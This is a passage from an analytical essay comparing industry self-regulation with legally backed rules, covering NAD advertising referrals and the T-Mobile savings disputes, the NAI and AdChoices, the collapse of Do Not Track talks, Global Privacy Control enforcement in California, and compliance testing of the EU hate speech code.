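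The best figures on what happens after NAD refers a case to the FTC come from BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019), in which NAD lawyer Alexander Goldman examined 19 referrals that the FTC closed in 2017 and 2018. Nine advertisers changed or dropped their claims, four went back to NAD, and the FTC investigated two others without taking further action. It did nothing in the remaining four cases. Goldman had an interest in showing that refusing to cooperate with NAD is risky, and his sample leaves out cases that were still open, which could include the slowest ones. Even so, refusal led to some response in 15 of the 19 cases. GALA's *Inside NAD 2025* reports that the FTC's consumer protection director promised in 2025 to keep accepting referrals.

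About two-thirds of the advertisers referred in 2017 and 2018 had never been through an NAD case. Companies that use NAD regularly have more reason to cooperate, because they will want their rivals to obey its next decision. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile all appeared in the 2025 cases as both challengers and defendants, but their disputes also show that this incentive can fail.

### T-Mobile's savings claim

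In 2025 Verizon challenged T-Mobile's claim that families could save 20% by switching. NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim, partly because customers would not expect a comparison of phone plans to include the value of extras such as streaming services. T-Mobile appealed and lost on the main points. It disagreed with the decision but promised to comply.

The advertisements that followed made much the same claim, and Verizon complained again. In October 2025 NARB recommended more changes, and T-Mobile agreed. The revised advertisements promised savings of "up to 20%" and added a short line about built-in benefits. After a second compliance review, NARB concluded in January 2026 that T-Mobile had made no bona fide attempt to comply. It decided to refer the case to the FTC, but appears to have held off when T-Mobile said it would ask NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence.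 BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026) describes these events.

By then, a new T-Mobile campaign was promising savings of more than $1,000 a year. This time Verizon sued, on 4 February 2026, and a federal judge blocked the campaign on 30 March (Reuters, 2026). T-Mobile's online calculator had put the saving at $1,404 a year, but the judge found that a fairer comparison reduced it to $228.84, according to *Court enjoins T-Mobile's "Save over $1000" campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026). The injunction came less than eight weeks after Verizon sued, whereas NARB had spent months on two rounds of compliance reviews for the earlier claim. By September, Verizon and T-Mobile had agreed to drop the court case, while AT&T and T-Mobile were suing each other over their advertising (Neenan, *T-Mobile Countersuing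 AT&T for False Ads*, 2026).

AT&T had meanwhile tested whether NAD's rules are binding. AT&T ran a commercial calling T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads" and issued a press release saying that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. NAD forbids companies to use its decisions in their marketing, so it demanded that AT&T withdraw the commercial and the press release. AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in federal court in Texas, argued that the company had never signed anything that bound it to those rules.

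T-Mobile then cited AT&T's lawsuit in declining to take part in an unrelated case that AT&T had brought against it over network capacity. NAD announced that it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). Nine days later AT&T dropped its suit, after NAD's parent organisation had retracted the demand and stopped opposing the broadcast of the commercial. T-Mobile's spokesperson called the outcome "bad news for industry self-regulation" (Broadband Breakfast, *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*, 2025). T-Mobile was not a neutral observer, but a non-profit body did give way to a large industry member that was prepared to sue.

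### Slow cases and light penalties

Critics of both systems say they are too slow and their penalties are too weak. The Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* objects that the ASA's enforcement relies heavily on advertisers' cooperation. In 2025 the ASA completed 89% of its formal investigations outside broadcasting within its target time. But that target is 60 or 115 days, depending on the type of case, and a seasonal campaign can be over by then. Neither the ASA nor NAD can take away the profits of a misleading advertisement, so a company that loses a case and withdraws its advertisement keeps whatever it has already earned from it.

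Referral to the FTC adds further delay, ranging from months to years. The FTC settled a complaint about Conair's cookware slogan within about two months of receiving it from NAD. But NAD referred COORGA, which sold a supplement that supposedly reversed grey hair, in December 2013, and the case lasted until September 2016, when the defendants agreed to pay $391,335. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Referral to FTC Ends with Discontinuance of Claims* describes a case in which the FTC took a year and a half to close an investigation of the footwear accessories company Implus without enforcement action, noting that Implus had by then dropped several of the disputed claims. Sometimes the FTC declines to act, as it did when ConsumerTrack refused to answer a challenge to its "free" credit scores. The agency cited its limited resources and other priorities, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing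 Letters*.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has had new powers to enforce consumer law since April 2025, and Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision* therefore advises companies to take ASA challenges more seriously.

Weak penalties matter less when companies lose little by complying. Most advertisers can obey a ruling by rewriting a sentence and still sell their product. T-Mobile had much more to lose because its savings claim was central to how it won customers from rivals. Its behaviour fits the inequality set out earlier.

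### The Network Advertising Initiative

Online advertising networks place ads on thousands of websites. In the 1990s they began using cookies, small files stored in the browser, to recognise the same browser on different sites and build a profile of its user's interests. The FTC and the Commerce Department held a workshop on the practice in November 1999, and the leading networks responded by forming the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI).

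Members of the Network Advertising Initiative agreed to principles that required them to tell people about profiling and let them opt out. In *Online Profiling: A Report to Congress* (2000), the FTC praised the principles and estimated that the members accounted for about 90% of the network advertising business. It still asked Congress for a law, because a voluntary code could not bind companies that stayed outside it.

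Congress passed no such law, and in October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend general legislation on online privacy. The NAI's membership collapsed to two full members at its lowest point, according to *The Network Advertising Initiative: Failing at Consumer Protection and at Self-Regulation* (2007), a report by the World Privacy Forum, an American campaign group. The dot-com crash closed several advertising networks in the same years, so the receding threat of a law was probably not the only cause. Membership recovered after the FTC returned to the subject with a public meeting in 2007 and new guidelines in 2009, and by 2011 the NAI had more than 60 members. Online advertising had also grown by then, so the recovery is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the threat of regulation increased membership.

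The World Privacy Forum's study reviewed the programme's design and records, so it produced no compliance rate. It found that the NAI had for a time admitted associate members who did not have to follow the principles. TRUSTe, the company that handled complaints, had gradually reduced its public reporting on them and then stopped reporting on the NAI separately. The opt-out was stored in a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the instruction not to profile them.

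### AdChoices and the tests of it

As the FTC's interest revived, the main advertising trade associations published a broader set of principles in 2009 and formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). The alliance later took part in talks about a browser signal against tracking. In 2010 it introduced AdChoices, a small blue triangular icon in the corner of an advertisement. Clicking the icon leads to an explanation of behavioural advertising, which is chosen based on a person's browsing history, and to a way to opt out.

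In *AdChoices? Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* (2011), Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested compliance by reading NAI members' privacy policies, trying their opt-outs and examining advertisements on the 100 most popular websites. Most members met some of the requirements. The most common failure was omitting the icon, which appeared on only about a third of the advertisements examined. However, the icon is compulsory only for behavioural advertisements, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether a company chose an advertisement because of someone's browsing history. A missing icon therefore indicated only a possible breach.

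Jonathan Mayer of Stanford University tested the opt-outs more directly in *Tracking the Trackers: Early Results* (2011). His team opted out of 64 NAI companies and found that 33 left their tracking cookies in the browser. The NAI's code did not forbid this, because it only required members to stop using browsing data to target advertisements. They could still collect data for other purposes, such as counting how often someone had seen an advertisement. But at least eight companies had promised in their privacy policies to stop tracking people who opted out, and appeared not to have done so.

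The NAI could therefore report good compliance with a code that did not give people what they probably thought they were getting. Leon and colleagues (2012), in *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Privacy Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, showed the icon and several taglines to 1,505 people. More of them thought clicking would let them buy advertising space than understood it would let them opt out.

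In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) used transaction records from an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of American advertisements went to users who had opted out through AdChoices. Those advertisements earned 52% less than comparable ones shown to other users. Each opt-out was therefore expensive, but the total cost stayed low as long as almost nobody opted out. A programme that made opting out easy would have cost its members far more.

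### The industry's enforcement record

The industry did some enforcement of its own. The NAI began publishing annual compliance reviews in 2009 and generally concluded that its members were meeting their obligations. The Council of Better Business Bureaus, which also ran NAD, set up a separate programme to enforce the DAA's principles. It announced its first six decisions in November 2011 and published more than 100 over the following decade. Companies typically agreed to repair a broken opt-out or add a missing notice. These cases are evidence that the programme was checking compliance, but they don't show how many breaches went unnoticed.

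The FTC penalised some companies for breaking their promises. In 2011 it acted against Chitika, an advertising network that let users opt out of tracking but did not tell them the opt-out expired after ten days. The next year Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser despite telling users it would not. The FTC's complaint cited Google's membership of the NAI as one of the assurances that had misled people. Mayer had discovered the practice by examining what Google's code did inside the browser.

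### Why truthful claims are easier to police

A false advertising claim has to be public to work. In the American system, such a claim usually draws customers away from a rival that has the money and expertise to challenge it. Verizon, for example, checked T-Mobile's savings calculator against its own prices, which few consumers could have done. Britain relies much more on complaints from the public, so rivals are not essential there. Both systems depend on people outside the company being able to see the advertisement.

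Tracking happens inside a browser and on companies' servers, where the person being tracked cannot see it. Competitors may have the skill to detect it, but they have little reason to complain, since they earn money in the same way and a stricter rule would apply to them too. The websites that carry the advertisements could refuse networks that break the code, but they also earn more from better-targeted advertising. That left regulators, a few journalists and university researchers to find the breaches.

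The Council of Better Business Bureaus had decades of experience with NAD when it began enforcing the DAA's principles, and the FTC backed both programmes, so inexperienced administrators or a lack of public authority are unlikely to explain the difference in results. The law is a more serious rival explanation. Deceptive advertising was illegal in the United States regardless of NAD's decisions, while tracking people without their consent was mostly legal, and the FTC could usually intervene only when a company broke a promise. An advertiser that defied NAD risked a case over the original claim, but a network that left the NAI could lawfully keep tracking people if it stopped promising not to.

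## Do Not Track and the legally backed signal that followed it

Privacy researchers designed Do Not Track to replace the advertising industry's cookie-based opt-outs with a single browser setting. By 2012 all the major browsers offered it, and the advertising industry had promised at the White House to honour it. Very few large websites honoured it. A nearly identical signal, Global Privacy Control, now has the force of law in California. Comparing the two helps show how much a legal obligation changes what companies do.

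### How the signal works

A browser loading a web page sends a separate request for each part, including the text, images, advertisements and any invisible tracking code. Every request carries headers, short lines of information such as the browser's name. Do Not Track adds a header that, according to PPC Land, is set to 1 if the user objects to tracking and 0 if the user consents, and is omitted if the user has expressed no preference.

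The header has an effect only if the company receiving it has programmed its servers to look for it and act on it. The header itself blocks nothing, so an advertising network can still set a cookie, record the visit and add it to a profile, and the user will notice no difference.

Mayer and Narayanan (2011), two Stanford researchers who helped design the header, compared it with the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out cookies in a submission to the FTC. The cookies reached about 70 member companies, while the header reached every company that received a request from the browser. The researchers also wrote sample code for reading the header on several popular web platforms, which took minutes per platform. Complying therefore took almost no technical work, and the real cost was the income a company lost by not using the data.

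Mayer and Narayanan thought outsiders could check much of companies' compliance. A modified browser could report, for example, that a company had set a unique cookie after receiving the signal. They acknowledged that it would be much harder to detect what companies did with the basic connection data that every server receives.

### P3P, an earlier signal that websites gamed

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, had already tried to automate privacy choices with its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a standard in 2002. Whereas Do Not Track sent a signal from the browser to the website, P3P had the website send the browser a machine-readable summary of its privacy policy, which the browser compared with the user's preferences.

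Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to take part in P3P, because its Internet Explorer browser by default blocked many third-party cookies that arrived without an acceptable P3P summary. But the browser could not check whether a summary was true, and it ignored codes it did not recognise. A website could therefore get its cookies accepted by copying a favourable summary or sending nonsense. Instead of a summary, Google sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted the cookies.

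*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the summaries of 33,139 websites and found errors in about a third of them. Some were honest mistakes, but thousands of sites used the same invalid summary, which online guides had recommended for getting around the blocking. Lorrie Cranor, who had led the P3P project, was pessimistic about its successor. According to *Back where it started*, she said in 2012 that websites always found something they wanted to do that a new privacy tool would break.

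Under P3P, a browser could penalise a website by refusing its cookie, but nobody verified what websites declared. Do Not Track called for a change in behaviour that outsiders could partly observe, but websites that ignored the signal faced no penalty.

### From a prototype to a White House pledge

In 2007, ten consumer groups asked for a national Do Not Track list modelled on the Do Not Call list, which lets Americans refuse telemarketing calls. The idea of using a header came in July 2009, when the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, later an engineer at Mozilla, built a prototype add-on for the Firefox browser. In his blog post *"Do Not Track" Explained* (2010), Arvind Narayanan noted that the header would be meaningful only if advertisers respected it, and listed self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation as possible ways to enforce it.

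The FTC endorsed the idea in 2010 but left the industry to work out the details. In January 2011, Stamm (2011) proposed adding the header to Firefox and noted that the definition of tracking was already "hotly debated". Two months later, *Do Not Track* (Mayer, Narayanan and Stamm, 2011) set out a draft standard for the header and how websites should respond to it. Congress was also interested, and FTC commissioner Rosch (2011) mentioned several pieces of proposed legislation in a speech also titled *Do Not Track*.

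The W3C's working group, whose members included advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics, first met in September 2011. It set out to write one document on how browsers would send the signal and another on what companies had to do in response. Most of the dispute was over the second. The fullest account of it is W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), by the group's co-chairs, Matthias Schunter of Intel and the law professor Peter Swire. The memorandum quotes both sides at length, though the co-chairs wrote it to justify a decision against the advertisers.

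At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the AdChoices opt-out, pledged to add browser signals to the ways people could express their preferences under its principles. It said it would start immediately and expected to finish within nine months. Daniel Weitzner, a White House technology official, told reporters that self-regulation would not solve the whole problem because some businesses would not sign up, according to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*. He hoped to encourage Congress to legislate as well.

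The pledge was narrower than it sounded, because the DAA's principles mainly let people opt out of targeted advertising. A month later, the FTC published its own requirements for Do Not Track, including an opt-out from most collection of behavioural data. The government and the industry had therefore announced that they agreed on a signal when they disagreed about what it meant.

### What counts as tracking

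People in the debate often called the two positions "Do Not Target" and "Do Not Collect". "Do Not Target" would let a company keep recording what a person read online but not use the record to choose advertisements, while "Do Not Collect" would stop it from building the record at all. In *The Trouble with ID Cookies*, Mayer and Narayanan (2012) wrote that the two sides had vastly different visions and had moved little towards agreement after more than a year of debate.

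By June 2013 the group had two rival texts. Swire had prepared the June Draft as a possible compromise, and the DAA and other industry members submitted an alternative.

| | June Draft | Advertisers' text |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of tracking | Keeping or using data that can be linked to a user, browser or device after the page has loaded | Keeping or using a list of the sites or pages someone visited across unaffiliated websites, linked to that person or device |
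| Interest profiles with the web addresses removed | Covered | Not covered |
| Targeted advertisements for people who send the signal | No | Yes, unless they also use the industry's opt-out |
| Cookies with a unique identifier | Only where a permitted use requires them | No specific limit |

The second row was the most important. Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained that a company could convert someone's browsing into interest scores and then delete the web addresses. Cookie number 1234 might have a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The advertisers' text did not count this as tracking, so the company could keep updating the scores and using them to choose advertisements. Aleecia McDonald, the group's former co-chair, objected that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did.

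### First parties and third parties

The group agreed that a website someone chooses to visit, the first party, should face lighter rules than the companies whose code is embedded in it, the third parties. Telling the two apart was harder. Mayer and Narayanan proposed asking whether a user would reasonably expect to be dealing with the company. Google is a third party when its advertising network collects data on the *New York Times* website, but a first party when someone opens Gmail. Common ownership complicated some cases. The *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News then had the same owner, but few people reading one would have expected the other to record their visit.

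This distinction also divided the industry. Google, Yahoo and Apple had direct relationships with customers and would keep much of their data under the lighter rules, while a small advertising network is nearly always a third party. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates in W3C Group Reach for Do Not Track Cyanide Pill* reported that Alan Chapell, a consultant to advertising companies, was concerned that the draft favoured the largest internet companies. Companies find it hard to agree on a code that burdens some of them much more than their competitors, even when they all expect a law.

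### Permitted uses

Both sides accepted that companies could keep some data for purposes such as security and debugging, but they disagreed about how much and for how long. Advertising representatives said that security work might need detailed browsing records for years, that auditors expected proof for about a year that an advertisement had appeared, and that accounting rules could require records for up to seven years. Invited experts did not fully support these claims. The head of the council that sets standards for measuring audiences told the group that the council had waived its requirement for companies that raised privacy concerns.

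Long retention periods would have left people who sent the signal with little protection, because the industry planned to keep the full records in the database it used for marketing and use internal controls to hide the detailed web addresses from marketing staff. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Jonathan Mayer proposed letting third parties use basic connection data for any purpose but generally requiring them to delete it after two weeks.

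A technical compromise seemed possible for a time. In June 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and Stanford researchers suggested sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests. An advertiser could then reach people who wanted a holiday in Hawaii without recognising any one of them. Advertising representatives were open to targeting groups but insisted on using a unique cookie to keep each person's interests up to date, and the privacy advocates considered that cookie itself to be tracking.

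### Microsoft's default and the rising cost

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send it by default, because it was supposed to express the user's choice. Microsoft argued that people would prefer a browser that automatically respected their privacy.

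Lenard (2012), a critic of privacy regulation at the Technology Policy Institute, suggested in The Hill's *Online Privacy* that Microsoft had a commercial motive for turning the signal on by default, since its own advertising business was small and the default would do much more damage to Google. Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer. In October the DAA said it would not require its members to honour signals that a browser sent by default. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, long after the negotiations had failed.

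The advertisers' fears went beyond one browser. Antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could also insert the header, and a website could not tell whether a person had chosen it. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, told the group that 20–25% of his members' users were already sending the signal and that he expected the share to reach about 50% soon. He said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but this was "no longer tenable". Wiley wrote that many technical experts predicted rates above 50%, possibly above 80%. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence for such figures, and the co-chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear.

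The share of advertisements shown to people who send the signal mattered so much because lost revenue rises roughly in proportion to it. If each of those advertisements earns 52% less, the discount that Johnson, Shriver and Du found for AdChoices opt-outs, a share of *q* reduces advertising revenue by a fraction of about 0.52*q*.

| Share of advertisements affected | Approximate revenue lost |
|---|---|
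| 0.23% (the AdChoices opt-out rate) | 0.1% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 42% |

The discount would probably shrink if most people became impossible to target, because advertisers would still want to reach them. The calculation also omits search advertising, which depends much less on tracking. Mayer and Narayanan had argued in 2011 that behavioural advertising made up at most 4% of American online ad spending and that many people would never turn the signal on. Even so, a promise that cost almost nothing at the AdChoices opt-out rate could become very expensive at the rates Zaneis expected.

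### The advertisers' text is rejected and the group falls apart

The co-chairs rejected the advertisers' text on 15 July 2013, after reading 27 formal comments and hundreds of emails. They accepted that the text would improve how companies stored data, but it did not use the signal to reduce targeting or collection. It therefore failed the group's own test that a standard should significantly change existing practice. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla had preferred the June Draft.

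Supporters of the advertisers' text replied that companies would adopt it, whereas few would adopt the June Draft. The co-chairs had named wide adoption as another test of success, and the group had known from the start that this test might conflict with the demand for significant change. W3C standards are voluntary, so choosing the stricter text could not make an advertising network follow it. *W3C rejects marketers' Do Not Track plan* reports that the Direct Marketing Association said it was surprised by the decision.

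Mayer resigned from the group at the end of July, and the DAA left in September. *How 'Do Not Track' Ended Up Going Nowhere* quotes the DAA's Lou Mastria, who wrote that after more than two years of good-faith effort the group could not produce a "workable" solution. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog left later because the standard would be voluntary and companies would have little incentive to honour it. Yahoo, which described itself as the first major technology company to implement the signal, stopped honouring it in 2014.

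The remaining members kept working on the documents, but the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. According to Gizmodo, only a handful of websites honoured the signal by then, the best known being Pinterest and Medium. Google's Chrome browser let people send the signal, but Google's own websites ignored it.

### Competing accounts of the failure

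Advertisers tended to blame the working group or the design of the signal. ClickZ's *Online Advertising, BATNAs & the Failure of Do Not Track*, an industry column, pointed out that more than 100 teleconferences had failed to settle what tracking was or what harm it did, and attributed this to the members' conflicting interests more than to the W3C's procedures. In 2018 Dennis Buchheim of the Interactive Advertising Bureau called the signal too blunt because users could not exempt sites they trusted. This objection is weak because the June Draft allowed exceptions that users explicitly granted.

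Browser makers blamed the companies that ignored the signal. Mozilla told Gizmodo that it was disappointed by low adoption and was planning protections that did not depend on websites' cooperation. Privacy advocates mostly blamed the lack of legal force. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring Do Not Track, while a telemarketer who called a number on the Do Not Call list risked a fine of up to $16,000.

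Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, put more weight on the process. They interviewed participants from industry, government and campaign groups, and described an organisation of engineers trying to referee a policy dispute among lawyers and lobbyists. The group repeatedly reopened issues, and participation fees may have favoured wealthier members. Tene and Hughes also thought Microsoft's default might have been the "death knell" for talks that had already stalled. Better procedures could have saved time but would not have removed the disagreement over unique identifiers, which both sides treated as essential.

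### Whether the industry had anything to fear

Narayanan told Gizmodo in 2018 that Do Not Track could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the advertising industry than a deal. The threat of a federal law had led the industry to negotiate around 2011, but that threat gradually disappeared. He thought the long negotiations then helped the industry by creating the illusion that self-regulation was under way.

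Much of the record supports him. The Do Not Track bills in Congress stalled in 2011 and 2012, and no federal privacy law followed the collapse of the talks. If McDonald was right that the advertisers' final text restricted companies less than their existing programme did, the advertisers were offering people less than they could already get without a deal. That suggests the industry did not fear the talks failing.

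Some people at the time still saw a threat of legislation. Lenard reported that in July 2012 senior Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee considered a privacy law long overdue. AdExchanger described a general view that blunt legislation would become more likely if the W3C failed. However, these are fairly weak signs of a credible threat, because a bill had to pass both chambers and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives.

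Browsers posed a different threat. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It with Do Not Track*, Mayer argued that companies could be in a difficult position without an agreement, because browser makers were developing their own ways to block tracking. Mozilla had announced a plan to block many third-party cookies in early 2013, but it did not block tracking cookies by default for all Firefox users until 2019. The failure of Do Not Track did eventually hurt the industry, through browser restrictions and the spread of ad blockers, but only after several more years of largely unrestricted tracking.

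The loss of the legislative threat is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In February 2011, when new bills were still appearing, Narayanan and Mayer predicted that comprehensive voluntary adoption "will not occur" because online businesses varied too much and trade associations worked by consensus. They asked for a law that would let the FTC define and enforce the signal. Zaneis attributed the industry's change of position to the growing number of users sending the signal. The cost of compliance rose while the threat of a law faded, and either change could have been enough to end the agreement.

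### Global Privacy Control

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives residents the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. Later amendments added the right to stop a business from sharing it for advertising across different websites. Exercising these rights one website at a time is tedious, so in 2020 the computer scientist Sebastian Zimmeck and others launched Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that makes these requests automatically. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) presented the signal's history to California's privacy regulator in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*.

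The newer signal works almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser adds a header with the value 1 to each request and makes the same value available to code running on the page. The main difference is that, under California's rules, a business "shall treat" the newer signal as a valid request to opt out of sale and sharing. For Do Not Track, another California law requires only that certain websites disclose how they respond. Reddit could therefore state publicly that it took no action in response to Do Not Track.

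In August 2022, the state's attorney general announced the first public settlement under the act, in which the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. Sephora had let other companies install tracking software on its website in return for advertising and analytics services. The attorney general treated this exchange as a sale of customers' data and accused Sephora of ignoring Global Privacy Control.

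Enforcement was then slow. The next example Zimmeck and colleagues list is a July 2025 action against the health website Healthline, followed by actions against the retailer Tractor Supply in September, Disney in February 2026, and PlayOn, a school sports company, in March. Disney paid $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the act, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

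Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025) notes that Colorado and Connecticut also recognise the signal and joined California in a coordinated investigation of businesses that ignored it. All three states had once given companies time to correct a breach before facing a penalty, but those periods had ended, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*.

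From January 2027, California law will also require major browsers to include a setting that lets people turn on such a signal (Maout, 2025, *Global Privacy Control (GPC)*). Many more people may then send it, which would raise the cost of compliance much as the spread of Do Not Track did. This time, companies that do business in California cannot lawfully withdraw from the arrangement.

### How many websites comply

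A legal duty has not produced general compliance. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, tested whether websites kept running trackers after the opt-out in states that require them to honour the signal.

| Year | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25% |
| 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 63% | 37% |

A 2026 audit by webXray, a company run by a former Google privacy engineer, found that most of the popular websites it tested still tracked users who had opted out. The company estimated that fining every offender could bring in billions of dollars, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). The regulator declined to comment. The audit can't be treated as a continuation of DataGrail's series because the two companies used different samples and methods.

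Both companies have a commercial interest in finding breaches. DataGrail sells compliance products, and webXray sells its tool to businesses and to lawyers looking for cases. Their method can also count lawful behaviour as a failure. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained at the same session as Zimmeck that a website may lawfully keep contacting another company after an opt-out if that company acts only as its service provider and faces limits on how it uses the data. A browser test also cannot detect a business that sells data directly from its servers, so some websites that pass may be breaking the law.

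Academic research also points to partial compliance. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly visited 11,708 websites and examined the codes sites use to record whether a visitor has opted out. They concluded that effective enforcement was important, especially against large publishers. Zimmeck also cited a 2025 study by Rasaii and colleagues, which found that turning on the signal reduced one kind of persistent tracking cookie by an average of 30%.

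Some failures are probably technical. Many websites rely on separate consent software, which may load only after the trackers it is meant to control have collected data. Global Privacy Control arrives with the browser's first request, as Wilson pointed out, so a properly built website can act on it in time. Other failures may be deliberate. Since January 2026 California has required websites to confirm that they have honoured the signal, and Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found many of the confirmations so confusing that he wondered whether they were meant to be.

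### How much of the difference is due to law

Compliance rose from a handful of websites under Do Not Track to perhaps a third of those tested under Global Privacy Control. The comparison is rough because nobody ran DataGrail's test on the older signal, but the gap is large, and the law is the most obvious reason for it.

However, Global Privacy Control also restricts less than Do Not Track would have. Under the June Draft, a third party could not collect or keep most data about someone who sent Do Not Track. Global Privacy Control covers only the sale and sharing of data, so a business can still build its own records and use service providers. Complying therefore costs businesses less, and some of the improvement might have happened under an equally narrow voluntary code.

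Timing is a less convincing explanation. By 2020 the public knew more about tracking, and many websites already had software for handling privacy choices. But *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) reported that the vast majority of websites were still ignoring the old signal that July, only months before the new one appeared.

Far fewer people designed Global Privacy Control than worked on Do Not Track, and they did not need the advertisers' agreement. This was partly because of the law. California's legislature had already defined the sale of personal information and required businesses to stop selling a person's data after an opt-out. Voters extended the law to sharing in November 2020, shortly after the signal's launch. The designers only had to specify how a browser would communicate the request, which had also been the easier half of the W3C group's work.

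The results since 2022 suggest that enforcement matters as well as the legal duty. Three-quarters of the websites in DataGrail's sample failed in 2023, the year after the Sephora settlement, when an individual company still had little reason to expect a penalty. By 2025, the failure rate had fallen by 12 percentage points. That fall is hard to attribute to any particular case because several of the main enforcement actions came late in the period or after it.

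A better test would be to send the Global Privacy Control signal to the same websites on the same day from states with and without a law requiring websites to honour it. The signal's meaning and designers would also be the same, so only the visitor's legal rights would differ. DataGrail tested only in states with such a law, so its figures don't allow this comparison.

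## Content moderation: the European codes on hate speech and disinformation

The European Union had voluntary codes for social media before it had a law to back them, whereas California passed its privacy law before anyone designed the browser signal that relies on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, persuaded large platforms to sign a code on hate speech in 2016, and a code on disinformation followed in 2018. Both became part of the EU's Digital Services Act in 2025. Civil society groups have tested the hate speech code since its first year, which has produced unusually good figures on whether companies kept it. The disinformation code is useful because its signatories had to decide which promises to keep just as those promises were about to gain legal weight.

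### What the platforms promised in 2016

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed the Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online on 31 May 2016. The three-page code contains 12 commitments. The most important was to review the majority of valid notices about hate speech within 24 hours and to remove or block the content where necessary. The companies also promised to ban hate speech in their own rules, train their staff, name contact points for national authorities and work with more "trusted flaggers", organisations that can report content through a special channel. More companies joined later, and by 2019 the signatories had 96% of the relevant European market, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019).

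The hate speech code covers speech that is already illegal. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to make it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin.

The Commission checks compliance by having civil society organisations test how platforms respond to reports of hate speech. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the process, drawing on surveys and interviews with the groups involved. For about six weeks, the groups look for posts they consider illegal and report them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignores a report, they send it again through the trusted flagger channel. They record how quickly the platform responds and whether it removes the post, and the Commission publishes the totals. Twelve organisations took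 part in the first round and 36 in the seventh.

The method closely resembles an earlier German test. In 2016 the organisation jugendschutz.net began checking whether Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were keeping similar promises to Germany's justice ministry.

### Seven rounds of results

| Test period | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
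| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 81% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| Late 2019 | 90.4% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| Spring 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The early improvement was large and fast, and the Commission credited the code. But Germany passed a law in 2017 that allowed heavy fines for large social networks that failed to deal with illegal posts, in many cases within 24 hours. Platforms that hired reviewers to comply with the law could also have used them elsewhere in Europe. The test has no comparison group of platforms outside the code, so the code's effect cannot be separated from the law's.

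The decline is just as hard to explain. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that every platform except TikTok reviewed notices more slowly in 2022 than in 2021. Twitter reviewed only 54.3% within 24 hours and Instagram 56.9%. The average removal rate rose slightly in 2022, but only because YouTube removed 90.4% of what the groups reported. Every other platform removed a smaller share than in 2021, and Twitter left more than half of the reported posts online.

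However, no company had broken its main promise, which was to review a majority of notices within 24 hours. A platform could fall from reviewing 90% on time to 51% and still comply. The target was precise enough to test, but it was too easy to meet once companies had built their review teams.

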